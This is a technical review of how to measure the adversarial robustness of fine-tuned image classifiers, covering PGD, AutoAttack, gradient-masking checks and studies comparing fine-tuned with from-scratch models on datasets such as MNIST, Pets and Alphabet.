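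The perturbation budget also depends on image size. If an attacker perturbs a 28 × 28 digit and then enlarges it to 224 × 224 by copying pixels, each pixel becomes an 8 × 8 block, so the $\ell_2$ norm of the perturbation grows by a factor of $\sqrt{64} = 8$. Copying the grey channel into three colour channels raises the factor to $8\sqrt{3} \approx 13.9$. An $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5 on the original digit then corresponds to 20.8 at the network's input. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) gives the general rule that, for a fixed change per pixel, the $\ell_p$ norm grows as $d^{1/p}$, where $d$ is the number of input values.

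By this rule the $\ell_\infty$ norm does not grow, but an attacker who perturbs the enlarged image still has an advantage. The attacker can set 64 times as many pixels independently, or 192 times as many values if the three channels can also be changed separately. Every perturbation of the small digit has an enlarged copy that the attacker can also use, so the true robust accuracy on the large image cannot be higher than on the small one.

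Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, studied digits enlarged by copying pixels. They proved that enlarging by a factor $b$ multiplies the $\ell_2$ budget at which no classifier can be safe by exactly $b$, so the task does not become harder to defend. Individual networks may still do worse, however. Ordinarily trained classifiers were much easier to fool on enlarged digits, whereas adversarially trained ones withstood about twice the $\ell_2$ budget each time the side length doubled. A fine-tuned model that reads 224-pixel digits may therefore look weaker than a from-scratch model that reads 28-pixel ones because of the input size alone. The comparison is fair if the attack changes the 28-pixel digit in both cases, or if both models are trained at the same size. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compares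 resolutions by the mean squared change per pixel that an attack needs for 90% success, which copying pixels does not affect.

### PGD first, then AutoAttack

PGD needs enough steps to reach the edge of the budget. Ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by at most 20/255, or 0.08, even if $\varepsilon$ is 0.3. For $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues found that attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of 1/255. They recommend doubling the number of steps to check that accuracy doesn't fall further, and starting from at least ten random points within the budget. An image counts as robust only if the attack fails from every starting point.

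The attack must also return the best point it finds. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that the PGD code in four widely used Python libraries returned the last point of the search, even when an earlier one had fooled the model. With such code, running more steps can make a model look more robust, because the search may find an adversarial example and then move away from it. A wrapper that records every successful point fixes this.

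Even a long PGD run can fail because of its loss function. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, has the gradient

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the score of class $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. If the correct class leads every other by 10 points, the other probabilities are small but not zero. Multiplying all the scores by 20 changes none of the model's answers, but the lead becomes 200 and the other probabilities fall to about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

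Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 model with this problem. It kept 79.7% accuracy under their cross-entropy attack and 40.2% under a fuller test, and dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make PGD far more effective. They proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

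$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 10, 4 and 1, with the first class correct, the DLR is $-6/9 \approx -0.67$, and it stays the same if all the scores are twenty times larger.

AutoAttack combines four attacks. The first is a version of PGD on cross-entropy that starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$, halves them when progress stalls, and continues from the best point so far. The second uses the same algorithm with a targeted form of the DLR loss, targeting each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 random changes per image without using gradients and keeps those that help the attack. The gradient-based attacks take 100 steps per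 run. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, to 49 published models whose predictions involve no randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one model, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues lost only about one point, to 88.5%, but another MNIST model fell from a published 64.25% to zero. On one CIFAR-10 model with 79.3% clean accuracy, FAB alone did not lower accuracy at all, while the cross-entropy attack lowered it to 40.0% and Square Attack to 20.4%. All four together lowered it to 18.5%, because different attacks succeed on different images. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, was the strongest or tied for strongest on all nine MNIST models, so a test on MNIST should not rely on gradient-based attacks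 alone.

The targeted DLR loss uses the third- and fourth-highest scores, so it requires at least four classes, and targeting nine wrong classes requires at least ten. For a fine-tuned classifier with fewer than four classes, the plain difference between the highest wrong-class score and the correct-class score can replace the DLR loss.

According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models. Its two PGD variants alone can take 1,000 gradient computations per image. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a version that needs less computation because it omits FAB, runs 40 steps instead of 100, and uses a quarter of the test images. The resulting accuracies were about half a percentage point higher than those on RobustBench, which is acceptable if the gap between two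 models is large. Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, call it a minimal test, not a final one.

### Which numbers to report

A write-up should report both clean and robust accuracy, measured on the same images, for the fine-tuned model and for a from-scratch model with the same architecture. It should also give the attack's norm, its perturbation budget and the budget's unit, the point in the preprocessing where the attack is applied, and the number of steps and restarts.

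Testing at several perturbation budgets is more informative than testing at one. Nearly every model withstands attack at a very small budget and none does at a large one, but the ranking of two models may change in between. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against budget until accuracy reaches zero. Attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation produce the whole curve in one run, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) proposes ensembles of such attacks.

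To compare models with different clean accuracy, Zhang and colleagues introduced the decline ratio:

$$\mathrm{DR} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

On Pets, the decline ratio is $(89.8-15.7)/89.8 = 82.5\%$ for the fine-tuned model and 33.6% for the from-scratch model. If the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one, this ratio is the share of correctly classified images that the attack causes the model to misclassify. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise scores attacks only on images that the model classifies correctly before the attack, so that existing errors do not count as successes.

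The decline ratio can mislead because it doesn't reflect how many images the classifier got right before the attack. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a perfect ratio of zero. Among the models that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10, one model's accuracy fell from 78.9% to 35.0% and another's from 90.0% to 36.6%. The second is more accurate both before and after the attack, but its decline ratio is worse, at 59.3% compared with 55.7%.

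The two models in a comparison also classify different sets of clean images correctly. The more accurate model gets more of the difficult images right, often by a narrow margin, and an attack flips those first. This inflates the decline ratio of a fine-tuned model whose clean accuracy is far above the from-scratch model's. It is fairer to compute the ratio only on images that both models classify correctly when clean, and to report it alongside the two plain accuracies.

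### Gradient masking and sanity checks

A model can defeat gradient-based attacks without being robust if its gradients do not lead towards its adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Its adapted attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

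"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" distinguishes three ways a gradient can become unreliable for an attack. It may be missing or wrong because a step such as rounding has no useful derivative, it may be random because the model makes random choices at test time, or it may vanish or explode in a very deep computation. An ordinary fine-tuned model can have the first two problems by accident, through JPEG compression in the preprocessing, dropout (randomly switching off units) left on, or batch normalization left in training mode. When a step has no useful derivative, the attack runs it normally but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. To handle randomness, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws.

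Masked gradients and real robustness can occur together. Rounding each MNIST pixel to pure black or white makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so PGD fails. But the digits are already nearly binary, and a change of up to 0.3 pushes at most 6% of the pixels across the threshold. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that an ordinary network with this rounding step was about as robust as the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. High $\ell_\infty$ robustness on MNIST may therefore come from a simple property of the digits that photographs lack.

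The following checks, mostly from Carlini and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues, catch many faulty evaluations.

| Check | Likely fault if it fails |
|---|---|
| With $\varepsilon = 0$, the attack code gives exactly the clean accuracy, and with tiny random noise almost the same | Different preprocessing or clipping in the clean and attacked tests |
| Accuracy does not rise as $\varepsilon$ grows | Badly chosen step size, or masking |
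| With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, accuracy is no better than guessing | Wrong units, too few steps, or masking |
| PGD does at least as much damage as random noise in the same budget | Noise outside the budget, or masking |
| PGD does at least as much damage as FGSM | Steps too small or too few, or masking |
| More PGD steps do not raise accuracy | The code returns the last point instead of the best |
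| Attacks without gradients do no better than PGD | Masking |

The noise comparison requires noise that stays within the budget, such as uniform noise between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\varepsilon$ exceeds the budget, because about a third of its values are larger than $\varepsilon$ in magnitude. Clipping to valid pixel values then weakens the noise. On a black MNIST background, it removes the negative half of the changes. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) gives a method for rescaling noise so that it has the intended size after clipping.

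Passing all the checks does not prove that the gradients are sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the five warning signs from Athalye and colleagues are not a sufficient test, particularly for defences that add random noise inside the network. Failing a check is much more informative, because it means at least one number in the evaluation is wrong or does not measure what it is reported to measure.

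### A published evaluation that fails the checks

John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, fine-tuned ImageNet checkpoints of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2 on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They tested each model with random noise, FGSM and PGD, with $\varepsilon$ from 0.001 to 0.5, and report the lowest and highest accuracy over that range. They do not state the norm, the unit, the number of PGD steps or restarts, or the preprocessing, and they did not train any models from scratch. The results for two of the datasets, in per cent, are as follows.

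| Dataset and model | Clean | Random noise | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet-50 | 99.50 | 7.31–73.63 | 36.94–77.44 | 31.89–58.98 |
| MNIST, DenseNet-121 | 99.66 | 24.68–76.34 | 33.24–78.24 | 21.23–69.23 |
| MNIST, MobileNet-V2 | 99.49 | 90.13–92.25 | 10.22–96.06 | 69.62–91.10 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 73.18 | 12.30–24.10 | 7.67–24.02 | 6.53–22.36 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 66.05 | 4.79–21.24 | 4.79–21.24 | 5.59–21.70 |
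| CIFAR-100, MobileNet-V2 | 61.09 | 10.97–17.79 | 3.49–17.82 | 4.10–17.02 |

The highest accuracies should be close to the clean ones, because the smallest $\varepsilon$, 0.001, is a quarter of a grey level on the 0-to-1 scale. This is less than the rounding error in an ordinary 8-bit image, so random noise of that size should have almost no effect. But ResNet-50 never exceeds 73.63% on MNIST under noise. Low accuracy under PGD alone would be less suspicious, since fine-tuned models can fail at very small perturbation budgets.

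The lowest accuracies are also inconsistent with one another. ResNet-50's accuracy on MNIST falls to 7.31% under random noise but only to 31.89% under PGD. The minimum accuracy is lower under noise than under PGD in four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, although the difference is under 1.5 points in three of these. It is lower under FGSM than under PGD in seven combinations, most extremely for MobileNet on MNIST, where it is 10.22% under FGSM and 69.62% under PGD.

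No single mistake explains all of these results. John and Behmanush call their noise "Random Uniform Gaussian", which leaves its distribution unclear. If it was Gaussian with a standard deviation of $\varepsilon$, it exceeded the budget, which could account for the 7.31%. FGSM may have done more damage than PGD because the PGD steps were too small for the largest budgets. Neither mistake would lower accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

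On CIFAR-100, each model's highest accuracies under noise, FGSM and PGD are within two points of each other but some 40 to 50 points below its clean accuracy. A preprocessing mismatch would explain this pattern if the attack code damaged the images before adding any perturbation, for instance by clipping normalized values to the range from 0 to 1. This explanation is inferred from the pattern, and running the attack code once with $\varepsilon = 0$ would confirm or refute it.

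The paper probably contains reporting errors too. DenseNet's minimum and maximum entries for noise are identical to those for FGSM, to two decimals, on both CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which two different perturbations are unlikely to produce. The text gives MobileNet's clean accuracy as 68.17% to 90.13%, but the table of clean results gives 61.09% to 99.49%. Both figures in the text appear in the table for random noise.

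The clean accuracies are plausible and still usable. ResNet-50 is the most accurate of the three models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and on MNIST the models are too close to rank. The attack results do not support a ranking by robustness, and without models trained from scratch for comparison, they do not support any conclusion about pre-training. John and Behmanush conclude that MobileNet "excels" at withstanding attacks on MNIST, but it comes last when each model is judged by the lower of its FGSM and PGD accuracies, with 10.22% against 21.23% for DenseNet and 31.89% for ResNet-50. The lower accuracy is the better estimate because a working PGD attack should be at least as effective as FGSM within the same budget.

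## Comparing the fine-tuned network with one trained from scratch

Almost every ordinarily trained image classifier fails under attack once the perturbation budget is large enough, so a fine-tuned model's failure is not evidence against pre-training. Researchers have compared fine-tuned and from-scratch models under the same attacks, with opposite results. The fine-tuned model was usually much easier to attack in a study that started from ImageNet weights, but harder to attack in an earlier study that worked mostly with digits.

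### Seven datasets and a very small perturbation

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on seven datasets, both from random weights and from an ordinary ImageNet checkpoint. The datasets include Pets, Flowers, CIFAR-10 and Alphabet, a set of synthetic letter images that is the closest of the seven to MNIST. They attacked the models with AutoAttack and with ten-step PGD at a budget of 0.5. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent.

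| Dataset | Attack | From-scratch model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | None | 60.62 | 89.78 |
| Pets | PGD | 40.23 | 15.70 |
| Pets | AutoAttack | 5.61 | 1.04 |
| Flowers | AutoAttack | 3.48 | 11.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 57.33 | 1.34 |
| Alphabet | PGD | 99.92 | 2.90 |
| Alphabet | AutoAttack | 99.69 | 0.00 |

Under PGD, the fine-tuned model scores lower by 24.5 points on Pets, 56.0 on CIFAR-10 and 97.0 on Alphabet.

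If the budget is measured in grey levels, as seems most likely, no pixel value changes by more than 0.002 on the 0-to-1 scale, a sixteenth of the usual 8/255. Saving the attacked image as an ordinary 8-bit file would undo nearly all of the change, because the values would round back to the originals. The test therefore measures how sensitive a classifier is more than whether someone could attack it in practice. A tiny budget is still sensible, because at 8/255 two ordinarily trained models would probably both score close to zero on photographs, leaving no difference to compare.

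The fine-tuned model's higher clean accuracy on Pets does not explain its larger losses under PGD, because it is also less robust on the images that both models classify correctly when clean. In the published figures, the from-scratch model withstands the attack on about 40 of every 100 test images. The fine-tuned model gets only about 10 of the 100 wrong before any attack, so both models classify at least 30 of those 40 correctly when clean. The fine-tuned model withstands the attack on at most 16 of the 100.

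### How the weakness could pass from the checkpoint to the new model

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to non-robust features that the network learned on ImageNet and kept during fine-tuning. To test this, they used universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is one fixed change $v$, within the budget, that alters the prediction for most images:

$$g(f(x+v)) \neq g(f(x)) \quad \text{for most } x.$$

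The attacker adds the same $v$ to every image, so they cannot tailor it to any one of them. Instead, $v$ has to act on patterns that the network responds to in many images. Zhang and colleagues computed such perturbations on the pre-trained network and added them to images from the new task. The perturbations fooled the fine-tuned model but had little effect on the from-scratch model. Both models had the same architecture and had trained on the same new-task images, so the difference must come from the starting weights.

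The perturbations worked from the first batches of fine-tuning onwards, whereas a weakness learned from the target data would have appeared gradually. The early batches are weak evidence by themselves, because the new final layer is still almost random and nearly any disturbance can change its output. It matters more that the perturbations still caused misclassifications after fine-tuning.

Vulnerability also grew with the distance between ImageNet and the target dataset. The three PGD comparisons in the table fit this, with the smallest gap on Pets and the largest on Alphabet. But much of the growth in the gap comes from the models trained from scratch, whose accuracy under attack rises from 40.23% on Pets to 57.33% on CIFAR-10 and 99.92% on Alphabet. The fine-tuned models score 15.70%, 1.34% and 2.90% on the same datasets, lowest on CIFAR-10 rather than Alphabet. Part of the pattern may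 reflect how easily a network can learn each task robustly from random weights.

Fine-tuning moves the weights comparatively little, which suggests why distance could matter. Features that separate dog breeds say little about whether a letter is an O or a Q. A network that keeps most of these features may have to amplify small differences between them, and then small changes in the image have large effects. The local Lipschitz value measures this steepness. For an image $x$ it is the largest ratio of output change to input change within the budget:

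$$\mathrm{Lip}(x) = \max_{0<\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \frac{\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}.$$

On Alphabet, Zhang and colleagues measured 367.4 for the fine-tuned model and 32.9 for the from-scratch model, a ratio of about 11. If the same change in features were enough to change either model's prediction, the from-scratch model would withstand input changes about 11 times as large.

The two networks may not need the same change in their features to change a prediction, though. Multiplying all the features by ten and dividing the final layer's weights by ten leaves every prediction unchanged, but makes the Lipschitz value of the features ten times larger. The comparison therefore also requires measuring how far the features must move before the prediction changes. On Alphabet, the attack results support the same conclusion without this second measurement.

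### AutoAttack narrows the gap on photographs

Zhang and colleagues' AutoAttack results contradict their statement that all their criteria agree. On Flowers, the fine-tuned model is more robust than the one trained from scratch, with 11.35% against 3.48%. On Pets, it is still less robust, but the gap shrinks from 24.5 points to 4.6.

If both attacks had the same budget, the lower figure is the better estimate of robust accuracy. The from-scratch model's robust accuracy on Pets is then at most 5.61%, and PGD overstated it by nearly 35 points. PGD overstated the fine-tuned model's accuracy even more in relative terms, because AutoAttack left that model with only 7% of its PGD accuracy, compared with 14% for the from-scratch model. The from-scratch model therefore still ranks higher on Pets. If the attack covered the full Pets test set of 3,669 images, the models differ by about 168 images,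 which is far too many to be chance. But both accuracies are so close to zero that a smaller budget would give a more informative comparison.

For an undefended network, it is unusual for accuracy to be 35 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. Few of the models that Croce and Hein retested had a gap that large, and those had defences that could make an attack fail. Vanishing gradients are a more plausible cause than too few PGD steps, because the loss should be close to linear over half a grey level. A network trained from scratch on a few thousand photographs can fit them almost perfectly, with scores so far apart that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero on many images. Dividing the scores by a constant before running PGD would show whether this happened.

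The two attacks may also have had different effective budgets, for instance because of a mismatch in pixel scale. The Alphabet results do not rule this out, because a classifier for simple letters could well withstand a somewhat larger budget too.

The reversal on Flowers may have to do with the amount of training data. The version Kornblith and colleagues used has only 20 training images per class, compared with about 100 in Pets and 5,000 in CIFAR-10. A model trained from scratch on Flowers therefore has little data from which to learn to classify accurately or robustly.

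On Alphabet, the stricter test lowers the fine-tuned model's accuracy to zero but does not change the from-scratch model's. Gradient masking probably does not explain the from-scratch model's 99.69% accuracy, since AutoAttack includes an attack that does not use gradients. Faulty attack code probably did not damage the images either, because the same fault would have lowered the from-scratch model's accuracy, unless the two models took differently scaled inputs.

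However, the 99.69% does not make the from-scratch model robust in the usual sense. The ordinary MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues failed under FGSM at a budget of 0.3, 153 times half a grey level. The fine-tuned model fails at a change that a plain letter classifier withstands easily, and this needs explaining. Paknezhad and colleagues offer a hypothesis that would allow for it. They suggest that training can produce decision boundaries that agree on clean images but lie at very different distances from them, because training images occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs and a network has many redundant parameters.

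### An earlier study that found the opposite

In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Yinghua Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) concluded that fine-tuning makes a classifier more robust. Theirs is a different group from Jiaming Zhang's, which did the work on ImageNet weights. Yinghua Zhang's group used FGSM for all its attacks, both white-box, in which the attacker knows the model's weights, and black-box, in which the attacker does not.

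Yinghua Zhang and colleagues trained a five-layer network on 600 labelled MNIST digits, starting either from random weights or from weights trained on about 604,000 photographed house numbers from SVHN. They attacked only the images that each model classified correctly when clean, so the fine-tuned model's higher clean accuracy does not directly raise its score. Under adversarial perturbations of up to 0.125, the from-scratch model kept 50.86% accuracy and the fine-tuned model 84.96%. Fine-tuning also improved robustness in four other comparisons, three between sets of digits and one from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, another set of small photographs with nine of the same classes.

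In all five cases the starting weights already came from the same kind of classes as the new task. The fine-tuned MNIST model had learned about digits from more than 600,000 labelled examples and the from-scratch model from 600. Yinghua Zhang and colleagues suggest that this accounts for part of the gain, because learning a robust classifier takes more data than learning an accurate one. Their further experiments support them:

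- With 50 labelled digits and a budget of 16/255, the from-scratch model scored 71.45% under attack and the fine-tuned model 85.49%. The from-scratch model improved considerably with more labels, while the fine-tuned model changed little. (The from-scratch model's clean accuracy of 91.59% is high for five examples per class, so the count may be per class.)
- Increasing the source dataset from 1,000 to 500,000 house numbers made the fine-tuned model more robust.
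- With 5,000 source images in each case, starting from USPS, a set of handwritten digits, gave a more robust MNIST model than starting from house numbers.
- A 28-layer network in place of the five-layer one gave the same ranking, so the small network does not explain the disagreement with the ImageNet study.

ImageNet has no class for the digit 7, so a checkpoint trained on it can't give an MNIST classifier the same advantage. Yinghua Zhang and colleagues used a version of ImageNet reduced to 32 pixels, but only as a common starting point for two networks in a black-box experiment. Their white-box results do not test an ImageNet checkpoint. Both groups found that a source more like the target gives a less vulnerable model.

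The two studies' attacks differ as much as their data. Yinghua Zhang and colleagues rescaled pixels to between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide as usual. If they applied their budget of 0.125 on that scale, it corresponds to about 16 grey levels, 32 times the budget that Jiaming Zhang and colleagues most likely used. A single step of that size can easily skip over inputs that the network misclassifies.

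The black-box results show that white-box FGSM overstated the robustness of at least one fine-tuned model, a USPS model fine-tuned from MNIST with 74 labelled digits. On FGSM examples computed on the MNIST network, its accuracy fell to 17.53% at a budget of 0.125, while a from-scratch USPS model stayed above 80%. The fine-tuned model's true robust accuracy at that budget is therefore at most 17.53%. FGSM examples computed on the fine-tuned model itself did less damage. The 84.96% on MNIST may also be an overestimate, as it has not been tested with an iterative attack.

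A second explanation in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* is that fine-tuning makes the loss less steep. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image was mostly close to zero for the fine-tuned model but exceeded 2 on some images for the from-scratch model. This is compatible with the high Lipschitz value on Alphabet, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks whenever a model is confident in a correct answer, even if its features change steeply. Small loss gradients may therefore reflect confidence, which does not protect against an attacker who takes many steps or uses another loss.

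The fine-tuned models of Yinghua Zhang and colleagues were more vulnerable than models trained from scratch to adversarial examples made on the source networks, yet they scored better under direct FGSM attacks. A fine-tuned model can therefore share a weakness with its source network without being weaker overall than a from-scratch model, which has weaknesses of its own. The universal perturbations of Jiaming Zhang and colleagues explain where a weakness came from, but only direct attacks on both models can show which is easier to fool. The results of those attacks are much clearer on Alphabet than on Pets or Flowers.

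### Digits withstand more than photographs

The robustness of a model trained from scratch also depends on the task, which affects how much robustness pre-training could remove. In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) trained LeNet (a small convolutional network), ResNet-50, and a network with one fully connected hidden layer, each on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They enlarged the digits to 32 pixels and copied the grey channel three times so that both datasets fitted the same networks. For each architecture, they trained 20 pairs of models with matching initial weights.

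They attacked the models with FGSM at eight budgets from 0.0125 to 0.3 and summarised each curve in one number. With $a(\varepsilon)$ for the accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$, it is

$$R = \frac{1}{0.3\,a(0)}\int_0^{0.3} a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon.$$

A model whose accuracy never falls has $R = 1$. If accuracy falls in a straight line, $R$ is 0.5 when it reaches zero at 0.3, and 0.25 when it reaches zero at 0.15 and stays there. Dividing by $a(0)$ removes the advantage of higher clean accuracy. ResNet-50's clean accuracy was about 99% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10.

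The MNIST models had higher $R$ than the CIFAR-10 models in all three architectures and at every stage of training that Kunhardt and colleagues checked, except that ResNet-50 showed no difference after the first epoch (pass through the data). Some CIFAR-10 curves rose again at large budgets, a sign that the single FGSM step was overshooting. Overshooting raises $R$ for CIFAR-10, so it can't explain why $R$ was higher for MNIST.

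To test whether the images or the classes were responsible, they blended each MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph in equal parts. They trained some networks to classify the digit in these blends and others to classify the object. After the first epoch, the digit classifiers were more robust than the object classifiers, although both were trained on the same kind of image. The digit classifiers were still less robust than networks trained on plain MNIST, so both the task and the images contribute.

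Kunhardt and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then on MNIST. Compared with training on MNIST alone, this made LeNet less robust throughout training. The fully connected network was less robust early in training but more robust from 150 epochs on, and ResNet-50's robustness was unchanged after the first epoch. None of these effects resembles the collapse on Alphabet. But they repeated the full training schedule for the second dataset, with an initial learning rate of 0.1 and 125 epochs for ResNet-50, which probably erased much of the first dataset's effect on the weights. Their smallest non-zero budget was also about three grey levels, so $R$ is hardly affected when a model fails at half a level.

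The three studies differ in too many ways for one to refute another. The budgets below are in grey levels where the published scales allow it.

| Study | Starting weights | Attack | Fine-tuned model compared with from-scratch model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiaming Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet | PGD at 0.5, AutoAttack | Less robust on Pets, CIFAR-10 and Alphabet, more robust on Flowers under AutoAttack |
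| Yinghua Zhang and colleagues | Mostly other digits | FGSM, up to about 16 | More robust in all five comparisons |
| Kunhardt and colleagues | CIFAR-10, for MNIST | FGSM, 3 to 77 | Depends on the architecture, usually no gain |

The Alphabet result is the most relevant to an MNIST classifier built from an ImageNet checkpoint, because it combines ImageNet weights with simple black-and-white symbols and holds under AutoAttack. It covers only one architecture and synthetic letters, so a builder should still repeat the comparison on MNIST.

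### Imagenette: a baseline but no direct comparison

None of these studies fine-tuned an ImageNet checkpoint on Imagenette and attacked it alongside a model trained from scratch. *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) provides part of a baseline, with three large architectures trained on Imagenette from random weights, though always with some form of adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in per cent for standard adversarial training and for the paper's own method, which tries to separate features that stay the same under attack from those that change.

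| Architecture | Standard: clean | Standard: PGD | Own method: clean | Own method: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 80.71 | 21.76 | 66.93 | 38.01 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 87.69 | 24.38 | 76.71 | 42.49 |
| ResNet v2-152 | 87.95 | 27.34 | 73.88 | 43.36 |

Wang and colleagues used smaller batches for the larger networks because of memory limits, so differences between the rows may not come from the architecture. Within each row, their method raises accuracy under PGD by 16 to 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 11 to 14 points.

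They did not include an ordinarily trained network on Imagenette. On other datasets, PGD reduced the accuracy of their ordinarily trained networks from 96.20% to 0 on CIFAR-10, and from 64.62% to 0.07% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 ImageNet classes at 64 pixels. An ordinary from-scratch model on Imagenette would probably do no better at the same attack budget. Comparing a fine-tuned model that had no adversarial training with the 21.76% in the table would therefore mostly measure the effect of adversarial training.

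Imagenette's classes all belong to ImageNet, so it is as close as possible to the checkpoint's training data. Both Zhang groups found that a closer source leaves the new model less vulnerable, so Pets is a better guide to Imagenette than Alphabet is. On Pets, the fine-tuned model was still less robust than the one trained from scratch, by 4.6 points under AutoAttack, but the overlap between Imagenette's test images and ImageNet's training set might hide a gap that small.

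A direct comparison would use the clean split with 500 test images and run AutoAttack at several perturbation budgets between about 0.25 and 4 grey levels, including one at which the from-scratch model keeps roughly half its clean accuracy. With 500 images, a gap of 24.5 points would be clear, but detecting a gap of 4 or 5 points would require a paired test such as McNemar's test.

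## Choosing which weights to update and when to stop

Which weights are updated and how long training lasts both affect how well a fine-tuned classifier withstands attacks. Most of the evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who attacked their models repeatedly during training instead of only at the end.

### Seven ways to adapt a checkpoint

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods fall between linear probing and full fine-tuning, training a small number of weights spread through the network. Most come from work on transformers. ViT-Base, the vision transformer that Li and colleagues used, cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches, represents each patch as 768 numbers, and passes them through 12 blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which mixes information between patches, and a feed-forward network, which processes each patch separately. The attention layer contains four 768-by-768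 weight matrices, called query, key, value and output.

BitFit trains only the new final layer and the bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds to its output. In the earlier layers, the weights that multiply the inputs stay frozen.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a trainable correction made of two thin matrices, so that

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has size $768 \times r$ and $A$ has size $r \times 768$. With $r = 8$, the correction contains 12,288 numbers, compared with 589,824 in the full matrix. Li and colleagues applied LoRA to all four attention matrices.

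An Adapter is a small network inserted into each block. In this set-up, it reduces the 768 numbers to 96, applies a nonlinear function and expands the result back to 768. Training changes only the inserted layers and the final layer.

Compacter inserts the same kind of module as Adapter but builds the module's matrices from much smaller ones, using Kronecker products, in which each entry of one matrix multiplies a whole copy of another. It trains about a thirtieth as many weights.

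The seventh method, (IA)³, learns factors that scale the keys and values in the attention layer and the activations inside the feed-forward network, without inserting any layers.

Not all of these methods carry over directly to a ResNet. The convolutional layers of a standard ResNet-18 have no bias terms, so BitFit could train only the 4,800 shifts in the batch normalization layers, plus the new final layer.

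### Robust accuracy peaks early and then falls

Li and colleagues fine-tuned 231 models, using all seven methods on each of six datasets. They used five of the datasets to test robustness to the attacks and the sixth to test robustness to distribution shift. Every model started from a ViT-Base trained on ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with 14 million images in 21,843 classes. Results for a checkpoint trained on ImageNet-1k might differ.

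Li and colleagues attacked the test images with PGD, using 15 steps of 0.25/255 and a budget of 1/255, or one grey level. They ran the attack after every 50 weight updates up to update 700, then every 1,000 up to update 3,000, and every 6,000 after that. They report that tracking adversarial robustness this way took about 2,100 GPU hours.

The early peak and later decline in robust accuracy are clearest on Caltech-256, a set of 30,607 photographs in 256 classes. With BitFit, LoRA, Adapter and full fine-tuning, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% around step 400 and then fell to about 10% by the end of training, slightly more slowly with LoRA and Adapter. The peak came within the first three passes over the data for all the methods, so someone who saves only the final model would miss it.

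Robust accuracy rises early on because the new final layer starts out random, so clean accuracy starts low, and robust accuracy can't exceed it. Li and colleagues attribute the later fall to non-robust features that the model learns from the new dataset and that add the last few points of clean accuracy, though they did not measure those features directly. The model's growing confidence is an unlikely cause of the fall, because it would weaken PGD and make robust accuracy look higher. They did not run AutoAttack, though, so the true robust accuracy may be lower throughout.

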